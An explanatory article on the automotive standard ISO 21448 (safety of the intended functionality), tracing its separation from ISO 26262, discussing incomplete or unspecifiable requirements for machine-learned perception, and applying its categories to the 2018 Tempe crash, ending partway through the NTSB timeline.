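# Insufficient specification and unknown hazardous scenarios in ISO 21448, the automotive SOTIF standard

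## Functional safety, driving automation and the origin of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 is a standard on road vehicles that behave dangerously even though nothing in them is broken. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in June 2022. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF).

In its definitions, ISO (2022) gives the example of a car driving on a highway with automated emergency braking, which brakes by itself when a crash ahead seems imminent. The system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle in front and brakes hard. This can happen even when every part works. The camera may have delivered a clear picture, the computer may have run its program as written, and the brakes may have applied the force the computer commanded. The driver behind still has to react to a car that slows sharply in fast traffic for no reason.

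The intended functionality is the function as the manufacturer specified it, at the level of the whole vehicle. SOTIF is the absence of unreasonable risk from its "functional insufficiencies", which are gaps or mistakes in the specification, or sensors and algorithms that cannot do what a situation requires. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers broken parts and faulty programs. ISO first published it in 2011 and revised it in 2018. Most of the vocabulary of ISO 21448 comes from ISO 26262.

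### Hazards, faults and the V-model

ISO 26262 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Automotive engineers identify hazards in the behaviour of the whole vehicle, so they count unwanted braking as a hazard but not a cracked solder joint. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 requires zero risk. Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that is "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts", a definition that leaves much open to interpretation.

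*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that ISO 21448 keeps the older definitions of risk and safety but modifies the definition of hazard. In ISO 21448, a hazard comes from hazardous behaviour, whatever its cause, and not only from malfunctioning behaviour as in ISO 26262.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, defines a failure as a situation in which a system no longer performs its intended function, and a fault as the known or supposed cause. A corroded connector and a programming mistake are both faults. ISO 26262 deals with random hardware failures, which occur unpredictably as parts wear out, and systematic failures, which result from errors in design or code and recur whenever the same circumstances do. Functional safety is the absence of unreasonable risk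 from the malfunctioning behaviour of electrical and electronic systems.

Work under ISO 26262 begins with a hazard analysis and risk assessment. Engineers list how the vehicle could malfunction and combine each malfunction with the driving situations where it might happen. They rate every combination for severity (how badly people could be hurt), exposure (how much of its time a car spends in such a situation) and controllability (whether the driver or other people could still avert the harm). Unwanted hard braking at motorway speed would rate high on severity and exposure, and might also be rated hard to control because the driver behind has little time to react. The same braking at walking pace in a car park would pose little risk.

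The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A, the least strict, to D. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough. Engineers then write safety goals for the hazards that need them, for instance that the car must not brake hard without cause. The level sets how rigorous the rest of the work must be. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) counts 83 methods for software development in ISO 26262.

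The rest of the work follows the V-model, named for the shape of its usual diagram. On the left arm, engineers refine each safety goal into system requirements, then into hardware and software requirements, and finally into designs for individual components and program units. At each step they check that the lower-level requirements together ensure the higher-level one is met. On the right arm, they test what they have built against the requirements at the same level of the left arm, starting with the program units, then the assembled system, and finally the vehicle against its safety goals. The result should be a safety case, which *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) describes as the argument that the safety requirements are complete and that evidence shows they are satisfied.

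A requirement on an airbag refines fairly naturally into requirements on a crash sensor, a threshold and an igniter, but the task of driving is harder to refine completely because part of it has never been written down. *How to Reach Complete Safety Requirement Refinement for Autonomous Vehicles* describes this as a growing semantic gap between one level of requirements and the next, and recommends that ISO 26262 prescribe more and smaller steps of refinement. That remedy would have kept the V-model. ISO 21448 is instead organized around classifying situations by whether they are safe and whether they are known, as *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) notes of the standard's 2019 predecessor.

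### Levels of automation and the operational design domain

How much a misread sign matters depends partly on whether a person is watching the road. The car industry describes this with six levels of driving automation, which originate in J3016, a document of the engineering association SAE. ISO 21448 adopts them:

| Level | What the automation does | What is left to a person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | No part of the driving | All of it |
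| 1 (assistance) | Shares the steering, accelerating and braking with the driver | Watching the road, responding to it, and taking over when the automation cannot go on |
| 2 (partial) | Steers, accelerates and brakes | The same as at level 1, except for the shared control |
| 3 (conditional) | Also watches the road and responds to it | Staying ready to take over when the automation cannot go on |
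| 4 (high) | Also copes by itself when it cannot go on | Nothing, as long as the car stays within set conditions |
| 5 (full) | The same as at level 4, but under all conditions | Nothing |

The main division in driving automation is between levels 2 and 3. At level 2, the car may steer and brake by itself for an hour, but the driver has to watch throughout and correct it when needed. From level 3 upwards, nobody has to watch while the system drives. Emergency braking does not fit these levels well because it intervenes only briefly and does not take over the driving. The scope of ISO 21448 names emergency systems separately.

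Driving automation systems of levels 1 to 4 work only under limited conditions, which the manufacturer specifies and engineers call the operational design domain (ODD). A manufacturer might specify a system for divided highways, in daylight, without snow, up to a certain speed. The ODD can include place, time and weather, as well as the state of the vehicle itself, such as its speed or the range of its sensors. When a car leaves its ODD, the driver or the system has to respond by taking over the driving or by bringing the car into what ISO calls a minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside.

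An ODD makes a safety argument easier, since a manufacturer that excludes snow from it need not show that the car can drive itself in snow. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that keeping the car within its ODD is also part of safety, and that without a driver this job falls by default to the automated system. The system then has to recognise conditions it was not designed to handle.

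### Detectors trained on images

Many of these systems find vehicles, pedestrians and signs in camera pictures with a model that engineers train on examples rather than program with rules. People first draw boxes around the objects in many pictures and label what each box contains. Delseny and colleagues write each example as a pair (xᵢ, uᵢ), here a picture and its labels, and the model as a function h with adjustable parameters θ. A loss function measures how far the model's output h(xᵢ) is from the label uᵢ, and training adjusts θ step by step to make the loss small over the whole set of examples. In the car, the trained model receives pictures that were not in this set. It outputs boxes, each with a class and a score, and the software acts on those whose score exceeds a threshold.

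A missed detection is an object that the detector fails to box. A false detection is a box drawn where there is no such object, as when the emergency brake mistook a road sign for a vehicle. Raising the threshold generally reduces false detections but increases missed ones, so the designer of an emergency brake trades needless braking against collisions. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) builds a safety case around such a component, the widely used detector YOLO in an emergency brake for pedestrians. Both kinds of error can occur without a fault. The training images are only a sample of what roads can present, and Delseny and colleagues count the resulting error among those intrinsic to machine learning.

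### From a subgroup to a standard

According to Delseny and colleagues, the people who revised ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018 found that they needed something beside the "failure-oriented" approach, because the limitations of a piece of equipment could violate a safety goal without any failure in the vehicle. Automotive IQ's *SOTIF* describes the group that formed to deal with SOTIF as a sub-working group within the revision.

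ISO 21448 was at first to be Part 14 of ISO 26262. Automotive IQ's *Rethinking Autonomous Vehicle Functional Safety Standards* reports that the breadth and complexity of the subject delayed the revision so much that SOTIF became a separate document. Sceptics also questioned whether it was needed, and Kurt Shuler, a vice president at the chip technology company Arteris, spoke of a "close vote" (Yoshida, 2019, *AV Safety Ventures Beyond ISO 26262*). Shuler himself thought SOTIF useful and necessary but not sufficient. These trade press accounts leave the exact sequence unclear, but the separation came early. Griessnig and Schnellbach (2017), in *Development of the 2nd Edition of the ISO 26262*, list a SOTIF working draft dated 24 February 2017 and already numbered 21448, well over a year before the revised ISO 26262 came out.

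In January 2019 ISO issued the text as ISO/PAS 21448, a Publicly Available Specification. ISO uses this format when people in a field want a document quickly, and it requires less agreement than a full standard. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) was 54 pages long and aimed mainly at emergency braking and at automation of levels 1 and 2. Users could consider it for higher levels, with the warning that additional measures might be necessary.

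Some users immediately applied the specification to higher levels of automation. For the US road safety agency NHTSA, Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) applied it to a generic level 3 "highway chauffeur" in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*. They examined how such a car might drift out of its lane, move into an occupied one or get stuck between two, and merged the SOTIF analysis with the early phase of ISO 26262.

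The full standard took three more years. ISO's members voted on a draft between January and April 2021, and ISO published the final text in June 2022. At 181 pages, it is more than three times as long as the specification it replaced. Its foreword lists the main changes. The scope now covers all levels of driving automation. Many definitions changed, mainly to clarify the hazard model, which describes how a condition on the road leads to dangerous behaviour and then to harm. A new clause covers the period after customers begin using the function, when the manufacturer must monitor for problems in the field and resolve them. ISO also expanded the guidance throughout.

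The treatment of machine learning also changed, though less visibly. The introduction to the 2019 specification mentions it in half a sentence, as one case of a function that fails to comprehend a situation, and an annex covers training. In the 2022 standard, the table that assigns causes of danger to standards has a separate row for the functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms, which it assigns to ISO 21448. The standard also uses the terms "hazardous" scenarios and "triggering conditions", where the specification and much of the research literature use "unsafe" scenarios and "triggering events".

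A second edition is under way. Work began on 14 October 2025 under ISO's Working Group 8, "Functional safety", according to DIN's *Road vehicles*, the German standards institute's project record, so the close vote did not split the committee. A study of the working draft began on 3 July 2026, the latest step recorded in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, the entry for the new project. National standards bodies have yet to vote on a mature draft, and last time about seventeen months passed between the opening of that vote and publication. The scope in the entry is still identical to the 2022 scope, which gives little indication of what the new edition will contain. The 2022 edition remains in force until the new one appears. ISO is also revising ISO 26262 and registered a project for a new version of its Part 9, on safety analyses, in October 2024.

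### What the standard covers

ISO 21448 applies to functions whose safety depends on proper situational awareness derived from complex sensors and algorithms. These include emergency systems and driving automation from level 1 to 5, in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. The standard excludes airbags and stability control because engineers have well-established ways to verify them.

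ISO 21448 excludes faults covered by ISO 26262 and cybersecurity threats, for which the table of standards refers to ISO/SAE 21434. It also excludes hazards that come directly from a technology, such as eye damage from the beam of a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with a laser. Electric shock, fire and similar hazards are excluded unless the intended function causes them.

ISO 21448 covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, such as a driver falling asleep while a level 2 system steers or switching on a highway function in a city. It also covers remote operation of a vehicle where this can lead to a hazard. The standard excludes feature abuse, which it defines as deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use, and it also excludes tampering with the system.

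Within these limits, the document offers what its scope calls a "general argument framework" and guidance on design, testing and operation. It does not set a level of risk for the manufacturer to meet. One of its examples of an acceptance criterion, the level of risk that counts as not unreasonable, is an accident rate of one per X kilometres, with X left unspecified in the standard itself. The manufacturer has to choose a figure or some other criterion, defend it, and then argue from analyses and tests that the vehicle satisfies it. Carmakers adopt such standards voluntarily, at least for the commercial advantage of being able to cite them, as Delseny and colleagues note of ISO 26262. They can apply both standards to the same emergency brake, using ISO 26262 for its faults, on the assumption that the specified function is safe, and ISO 21448 for the road sign.

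## The assumption in ISO 26262 that the specified function is safe

In the introduction to ISO 21448, ISO (2022) explains that functional insufficiencies need their own measures because ISO 26262 "assumes that the intended functionality is safe" and addresses faults that make a vehicle deviate from it. This assumption is easy to confuse with the claim that hazards come from deviations from what the designers intended, and with the claim that the requirements on every component are complete, so that engineers can check each level of the design against the level above. The three come from different parts of ISO 26262, and one can be false while the others are true.

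### Deviations, safe functions and complete requirements

ISO 26262 defines a hazard as something that only malfunctioning behaviour of the "item", the vehicle function under analysis, can cause. Malfunctioning behaviour means a failure, or behaviour that departs from the design intent. A diagram in *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025), by the engineering company HORIBA MIRA, makes the same distinction. It divides the causes of unsafe behaviour into unintended behaviour, which includes malfunctions and cyberattacks, and intended behaviour, which is the subject of SOTIF.

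The definition leaves room for other sources of harm. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) points out that a note in the 2011 edition restricts it to the scope of the standard and gives "potential source of harm" as the more general meaning. That scope excludes "nominal performance", or how well a system does its job when it works as designed. One of the examples in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2011) is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the one in front.

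The assumption that the intended function is safe comes from the hazard analysis. Engineers take a description of the function as given and ask how the function could malfunction. For an emergency brake, they would list braking without cause, braking too weakly, braking too late and not braking at all. If the specified following distance for a cruise control is too short, a car that keeps this distance is working as specified, so the analysis need not mention the short distance.

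A manufacturer can study deviations from the intended function without assuming that the function itself is safe. It needs that assumption only to conclude that the car is safe. The hazard analysis is meant to support a narrower conclusion, given in *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020), that a function is functionally safe if it fulfils a complete set of safety goals.

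The claim about complete requirements belongs to the left arm of the V-model. A test can show that software is correct only relative to a requirement, so no test against the requirements can fail on an input that no requirement covers. The checks from program unit up to vehicle therefore support the safety goals only if the requirements at each level cover everything the level above needs.

Even a system as simple as an airbag can work as specified and still cause an accident. In 2012, shortly after the first edition of ISO 26262, Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues discussed such a case, the subject of a 2009 German Federal Court decision, in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*. An airbag usually has two safety goals, to open in an accident and not to open otherwise. The designers had defined an accident as acceleration above a certain value in a certain direction.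 A pothole produced the same acceleration, and the airbag opened and caused an accident.

This airbag met its specification but violated a safety goal. Whether it malfunctioned depends on whether "design intent" means the specification or the purpose behind it. ISO 21448 resolves this ambiguity for its own purposes by equating the intended function with the specified one. It also states that intended behaviour takes into account the "capability limitations" of the chosen components and technology. On this reading, a camera that misreads a sign because of its limited resolution has not deviated from the intended behaviour.

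### The gap between safety goals and software

Spanfelner and colleagues, who worked for the certification company TÜV SÜD and the supplier Bosch, thought driver assistance made the airbag's problem much worse. For example, a safety goal might be that a car must not brake without cause, but nobody can test "without cause" directly. Engineers might translate the goal into the requirement that the brake must not activate when the system detects no obstacle, and then translate "obstacle" into patterns in a sensor signal.

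Each translation relies on a "deductive model", the knowledge and assumptions that connect one description of the system with the next. Spanfelner and colleagues treat a description as a set of functions *f: I → O* from inputs to outputs. A deductive model is then a mapping *F: A → B* from the inputs, outputs and functions of description *A* to those of description *B*. It is complete if it maps every input, output and function of *A*.

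An oversimplified model treats two things as the same when the system should tell them apart, such as a pothole and a crash. Engineers have such a model before they build the system, so they can study its errors in advance. For airbags, experience suggests that the ambiguous range of accelerations is too small to matter much in practice.

An underspecified model contains only examples. For a camera, these might be thousands of hours of labelled driving footage, which still cover very little of what can happen on roads. Engineers choose a general kind of function and adjust its parameters until it fits the examples. Spanfelner and colleagues give the example of a few points that lie close to a straight line but come from a sine curve. A line can fit these points well, but no choice of parameters will make it follow the curve. They argue that nobody can judge the effect of such gaps in advance,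 even in theory.

This leaves a gap in the V-model between the safety goals and the software requirements. The safety goals concern braking, but the software requirements describe a general-purpose procedure that has little to do with braking until engineers fit it to the data. Testing every neuron of an untrained neural network shows only that each neuron works correctly. The remaining tests show that the software handles the sample data, which is not enough to show that it meets the safety goal.

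The problem does not depend on machine learning, though. The main example in the paper is an emergency brake with a radar that cannot measure height, so a drink can or a manhole cover may look like a car. The brake also has to predict what will happen, because physical constraints alone would show that a collision was unavoidable only several hundred milliseconds beforehand. To brake early enough to be useful, it has to rely on assumptions about reaction times, tyres and the behaviour of other drivers, some of which will be false in some situations.

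Since Spanfelner and colleagues considered such errors unavoidable, they proposed measuring them and accepting a small residual risk. Engineers would identify the conditions that impair the sensor, test combinations of them and estimate how often the system detects an object that is not there. They would combine this rate with the probability of the other conditions needed for dangerous braking, and compare the result with a rate the manufacturer had declared acceptable. After release, the manufacturer would monitor how often violations occurred.

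The paper proposed that the second edition of ISO 26262 should cover these insufficiencies. It argued that if ISO excluded them for driver assistance, it would have to exclude them for airbags and stability control too, which would leave the standard largely useless. ISO instead covered them in a separate document that excludes airbags and stability control. That document calls for acceptance criteria and validation targets similar to the rates in the paper. This is a reasonable practical answer, but it implies that airbags have insufficiencies too.

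### Requirements for recognising a pedestrian

Salay and colleagues applied the argument to machine learning in general. A training set is necessarily incomplete, so it cannot serve as a specification. Training is also not verification, because it fits the model to the same examples that define correct behavior.

They also made a stronger claim, taken from Spanfelner and colleagues, that some perception may be "inherently unspecifiable". A car has to recognise human categories such as pedestrians, and they cited psychological evidence that rules capture such categories only partly and that examples are also needed. If this is right, more work on the requirements would not make the specification complete.

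Salay and Czarnecki's longer report of 2018, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, gives completeness an exact meaning. A complete specification allows exactly one output for each legal input, while a partial one may allow several. For a detector *F* that answers yes or no to an input *I*, a partial specification can consist of a sufficient condition and a necessary one:

- If *I* meets the sufficient condition, then *F(I)* = yes. An upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all properly connected, is very likely a pedestrian.
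- If *F(I)* = yes, then *I* meets the necessary condition. A pedestrian is very likely under eight feet tall.

A person in a wheelchair does not meet the first condition, and a dustbin meets the second. Only the examples specify how to classify inputs that fall between the two conditions. Even the sufficient condition is hard to use, because "leg" and "torso" are no easier to specify in pixels than "pedestrian".

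Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how many of the verification and testing methods that ISO 26262 recommends for software remain usable when the specification is missing or the model cannot be interpreted. They gave highly recommended methods double weight and averaged over the four integrity levels. With an interpretable model but no specification, about half of the verification methods and about half of the testing methods remain usable. With a specification but an uninterpretable model, 97% of the testing methods remain usable but only 26% of the verification methods. They did not score an uninterpretable model without a specification, which is the usual situation for a neural network that detects pedestrians. The scores do not measure how many errors each method would find.

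Neither paper recommends banning machine learning. The 2018 report proposes a decision gate at the start of software development, where engineers determine whether they can specify a safety requirement completely. If they can, they should program it. Otherwise they may train a model, but must write the strongest partial specification they can and a separate specification for the data. They must then check that the two together cover the inputs adequately. The 2017 paper recommends redundant detectors with different models and training sets, so that a disagreement can reveal an error. It advises against "end-to-end" systems, which learn to steer directly from sensor data, because they have no stable components to which engineers could assign requirements.

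### Testing the argument

Put together, the case against relying on ISO 26262 alone has four steps:

1. ISO 26262 establishes that software is safe by checking it against requirements derived from safety goals.
2. These checks support a safety goal only if the requirements are complete.
3. Nobody can write complete requirements for recognising the things around a car.
4. Software that recognises such things can therefore pass every check and still violate a safety goal.

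The first step omits that engineers also validate the vehicle against the safety goals themselves, at the top of the right arm of the V-model, and a car that braked for drink cans could fail there. Spanfelner and colleagues acknowledge this, but they complain that ISO 26262 gives no guidance on handling errors of this kind, and in particular no failure rates for them. Without such guidance, a few weeks of successful driving might look like sufficient evidence.

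The second step is too strong, as a counterexample from Salay and Czarnecki shows. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" has no complete specification, but "detect obstacles within 10 meters" can have one, and a car that avoids every obstacle also avoids every pedestrian. A cautious requirement can thus replace an unspecifiable one. However, this works only when designers have to guard against one kind of error. A car that brakes hard for every obstacle will also brake for a drink can and endanger the driver behind. Emergency brakes, like airbags, have safety goals against both failing to activate and activating unnecessarily, so too much caution violates one of them.

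The third step depends on the level of the requirement. Salay and colleagues accept that "identify pedestrians" is complete enough as a high-level requirement for engineers to trace it to a hazard. The difficulty begins when engineers have to state which images contain a pedestrian. The psychological evidence is about how people form categories. It makes it plausible that no list of rules will suffice, but it does not prove that no adequate specification for a car could exist.

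With these corrections, the conclusion still holds for an emergency brake, but it is a conclusion about evidence. The checks do not show whether the car is safe or dangerous.

It is also unclear whether ISO 26262 demands complete requirements or its method merely depends on them. But at the top of the V-model, according to Warg and colleagues, the 2018 edition explicitly requires an argument that the set of safety goals is complete and consistent, and a review of it with the highest degree of independence the standard defines. They doubt that anyone can make this argument for automated driving, because the number of situations to consider is virtually infinite and the car's decisions affect which of them it encounters.

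Warg and colleagues give the example of a fault that limits a car's braking to 4 m/s² on dry asphalt. This is a hazard if a human driver expects the full braking force. An automated system with information about the limit could slow down and keep a greater distance, so the same fault need not make its driving unsafe. They therefore suggest defining safety goals as maximum frequencies for types of incident, such as a collision with a pedestrian above a certain speed. If every conceivable incident belongs to exactly one type, the list is complete by construction. Engineers still have to show that the car stays below these frequencies.

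The wording of ISO 26262 is weaker at the software level. The 2018 report reproduces the relevant requirements from Part 6, which covers software. The safety requirements must address each software function whose failure could violate a higher-level requirement, and the specification of a unit must describe its behaviour "to the level of detail necessary" for implementation. A team that trains a detector on images could claim to have met the literal wording of the second requirement, since it did implement the unit. Salay and Czarnecki nevertheless read these requirements as calling for a complete specification, and conclude that machine learning cannot directly satisfy them.

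Part 8, to which Part 6 refers for verifying requirements, lists completeness among the properties of a set of safety requirements, but only in the sense that each level must fully implement the level above. A complete set of requirements can therefore still fail to anticipate something on the road. For example, an airbag specification can fully implement the rule about acceleration and still fail at a pothole. The standard assumes that the translation from the world into requirements was adequate. Spanfelner and colleagues make the same point when they call the suitability of the deductive models an implicit assumption of ISO 26262.

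### Missing requirements as systematic faults

A forgotten requirement looks like the cause of a systematic failure, because the car will misbehave every time the omitted situation arises and only a design change will stop it. ISO 26262 might therefore seem to cover insufficient specification already. Spanfelner and colleagues partly agree. They say a program that handles the sample data correctly contains no systematic error from the software designer's point of view, but does contain one with respect to the safety goals, because somebody chose an unsuitable model or collected too little data.

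ISO acknowledges in the introduction to ISO 21448 that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, but states that the measures against them are specific to the new standard and complement those of ISO 26262. This separates the two standards by their measures and leaves open whether functional insufficiencies differ in kind from systematic faults.

Salay and Czarnecki summarise the approach of ISO 26262 to software as the principle that sufficiently rigorous development reduces the risk from software failures to an acceptable level. Engineers following this principle do not have to measure how often the software errs. Omitting that measurement is reasonable for a forgotten rule about following distance, which a careful review might find and a new requirement would fix, but much less so for a detector that will always misread some signs, however carefully the team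 works. For such a detector, the manufacturer needs to know how often the error occurs and under what conditions, and ISO 21448 adds this analysis.

Which standard covers a simple omission in the specification is therefore partly a matter of convention. This can cause trouble because ISO 21448 excludes faults covered by ISO 26262, and ISO 26262 excludes nominal performance. If the team applying ISO 26262 regards a missing requirement as a performance problem and the team applying ISO 21448 regards it as a design fault, each may leave it to the other. ISO allows the process for finding requirements to include aspects of both standards, and a company that uses one process for both would reduce this risk.

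The third edition of ISO 26262, now in preparation, keeps the boundary between malfunctions and nominal performance. ISO's project entries for the parts on hardware and general guidance, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* and *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10*, list a twelve-week vote on the drafts opening on 14 October 2026. Both scopes still cover hazards "caused by malfunctioning behaviour" and exclude nominal performance. A note adds that other safety standards can complement ISO 26262. According to DIN, ISO is also renaming Part 3, which contains the hazard analysis, from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level". The new title does not indicate that the analysis will cover the safety of the intended function, but any such change would probably appear in that part. The same working group is responsible for ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so the boundary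 looks deliberate.

### What ISO 21448 gives up and what it keeps

Unlike ISO 26262, ISO 21448 does not require a hazard to result from a malfunction, so unnecessary braking is a hazard whether a short circuit or a road sign caused it.

ISO 21448 also drops the assumption that the specified function is safe. Engineers still start from a specification, but they examine it for dangers and change it when they find some. ISO calls such a change to the functional specification a "functional modification". For example, a manufacturer might restrict an emergency brake to moving objects, so that it no longer reacts to drink cans or stationary cars. Spanfelner and colleagues had mentioned this option but treated it as outside their subject.

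ISO 21448 only partly drops the assumption that requirements are complete. It defines an insufficiency of specification as a specification, "possibly incomplete", that contributes to hazardous behaviour, and states that engineers may not know of it at a given time. This allows for gaps that nobody has found, though the standard's own method may still need some other kind of completeness. But the standard keeps the practice of deriving requirements and verifying the system against them. In 2018 Salay and Czarnecki observed that the SOTIF draft dealt with performance limits in the hazard analysis and the safety concept but set no requirements for software development like those in Part 6 of ISO 26262. The 2022 edition has separate guidance on verifying sensing, planning algorithms and actuation, but it still relies on teams using ISO 26262 to deal with software faults.

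ISO 21448 takes its definitions of risk and unreasonable risk unchanged from the 2018 vocabulary of ISO 26262. That vocabulary is its only normative reference, meaning that some of the vocabulary's content counts as part of the requirements of ISO 21448. The same definition of risk therefore applies to a rear-end collision whether a fault or a misread sign led to it. ISO holds that an acceptable level of safety requires the absence of unreasonable risk from both kinds of cause, so a manufacturer cannot excuse dangerous emergency braking by showing that the system works as specified.

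## Insufficiency of specification and performance insufficiency

ISO defines an insufficiency of specification as a "specification, possibly incomplete", and a performance insufficiency as a "limitation of the technical capability". In both definitions, the specification or limitation must contribute either to hazardous behaviour or to an inability to deal with reasonably foreseeable indirect misuse, and one or more triggering conditions must activate it.

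Direct misuse, such as using a highway function in a city, can cause hazardous behaviour, so ISO 21448 treats it as a potential triggering condition. Indirect misuse, such as falling asleep while using level 2 automation or unbuckling a seat belt, does not cause the hazardous behaviour but makes it harder to control or an accident more severe.

One of ISO's examples of insufficient specification is an adaptive cruise control whose rule for following distance is incomplete, so the car gets too close to the one in front. Another is a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omits the sign. For performance insufficiencies, ISO lists limited computing performance, limited sensor range and limited actuation. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies these examples to highway driving functions, where the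 technical limits are those of the computer, the front radar and the steering system. The two kinds of insufficiency need different fixes, since a better radar would not correct the rule for following distance.

### What the definitions imply

Every sensor has a finite range and every specification omits something. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that some radar pulses never return, some objects hide others, and noise makes any picture of the surroundings uncertain. Such a gap or limit is an insufficiency only if it can contribute to hazardous behaviour or to uncaught misuse. A radar with a range of 80 metres may contribute to hazardous behaviour in a car that drives at 130 km/h but be adequate in a shuttle that drives at 20 km/h. Until engineers have established that a gap or limit can contribute in this way, ISO 21448 allows them to call it a "potential" insufficiency.

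The definitions set no threshold for how often the hazardous behaviour must occur. A limitation that leads to dangerous braking once in a billion kilometres is still an insufficiency. Whether the resulting risk is unreasonable is a separate judgement, so a car can have functional insufficiencies and still achieve SOTIF.

Insufficiencies can be unknown, so a manufacturer cannot show that a specification is sufficient merely by reporting that nobody has found any.

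Specification can be insufficient for the whole vehicle, where it concerns how the car should behave, or for an element such as a camera or a program that predicts where other road users will go. The scope of the standard mentions performance insufficiencies only for elements, but a note to the definitions allows them at vehicle level too. This difference seems to matter little, since a car's technical limits come from its parts. These include non-electronic parts such as the windscreen, whose optical properties can affect the performance of a camera behind it.

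ISO also uses "specification" more broadly than many companies do. The term includes requirements that engineers derive from the specification proper, the assumptions of other systems or safety analyses, even if they exist only in a database. The detection rate a carmaker requires of a camera is therefore part of the specification.

### Gaps, wrong rules, faults and mistaken expectations

Suppose a car with adaptive cruise control closes in dangerously on the vehicle in front. There could be several reasons:

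- The specification gives a following distance for dry roads only, and the road is icy.
- The specification demands a gap of half a second at every speed.
- The radar detects motorcycles too late.
- A corroded connector has cut off the radar.
- The driver thinks the cruise control is on, but it is off.

The icy road is an example of an incomplete specification, and the half-second gap is an example of an incorrect one. ISO's phrase "possibly incomplete" allows for both. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* summarises insufficient specification as incomplete requirements, but Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, also count incorrectly specified behaviour, such as an inadequate level of braking in some scenario. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* reports a real case in which developers had programmed a driving automation system to roll through stops at up to 5.6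 mph, which violated traffic laws and led to a recall in the United States. The rule covered stop signs but specified the wrong behaviour, so it was incorrect rather than incomplete.

A reviewer who knows the traffic laws can find an incorrect rule by reading the specification, but has to think of the situation first to notice that a rule is missing. *Risk Management Core* (2023) traces insufficient specifications to missing knowledge of the behaviour that the environment requires. It also criticises ISO 21448 for giving general guidelines on identifying performance insufficiencies while referring to no method for identifying insufficient specifications. The standard has a subclause on performance insufficiencies and countermeasures, with no counterpart for specifications. But the criticism is slightly overstated, because the standard's bibliography lists the handbook for STPA, a hazard analysis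 in which engineers ask when a command would be unsafe and derive requirements from the answers.

The corroded connector is a fault. FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in a taxonomy of automated mobility, describes a fault as an "abnormal condition". The radar that detects motorcycles too late is in its normal condition, and every other radar of the same design would also detect them too late.

This test works less well for wrong rules than for hardware. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a glossary for users of safety analysis software, describes failure as the loss of the ability to perform a function "as required". It notes that this is stronger than "as specified", so an incorrect specification can also cause a failure. On that reading, the rule about stop signs could also fall under ISO 26262. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) follows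 ISO's convention and leaves systematic failures and errors to ISO 26262.

A driver who wrongly thinks the cruise control is on is experiencing what ISO calls mode confusion. Drivers can also misunderstand what a function does. If a manufacturer restricts an emergency brake to moving objects, some drivers will still expect it to stop for a parked car. ISO notes that intended behaviour may differ from the driver's expectation without posing an unreasonable risk, so the misunderstanding alone is not an insufficiency. However, ISO 21448 also covers confusing displays and controls, and it recognises that overconfidence in a system can lead to misuse. If the car cannot catch foreseeable misuse because of a missing requirement or a weak sensor, the specification or the sensor is insufficient.

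### The Tempe crash

Accidents often have several of these causes. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

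The car was a Volvo XC90 with an automated driving system that Uber was still developing. The system had been driving for about 19 minutes, while an operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over when necessary. The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and the investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car. The design of the system is enough to explain what happened, although these findings do not exclude a hidden programming error. ISO 21448 did not yet exist, and it covers production vehicles rather than prototypes, so its categories can only be applied to the causes in hindsight.

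The car had a lidar, eight radars and a set of cameras. The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from a goal typical of the class, such as following the lane for a vehicle, and from the object's tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already detected it. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as static. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions.

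The NTSB's timeline shows what this did to a person walking steadily across the road:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately static and along the left lane |
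| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

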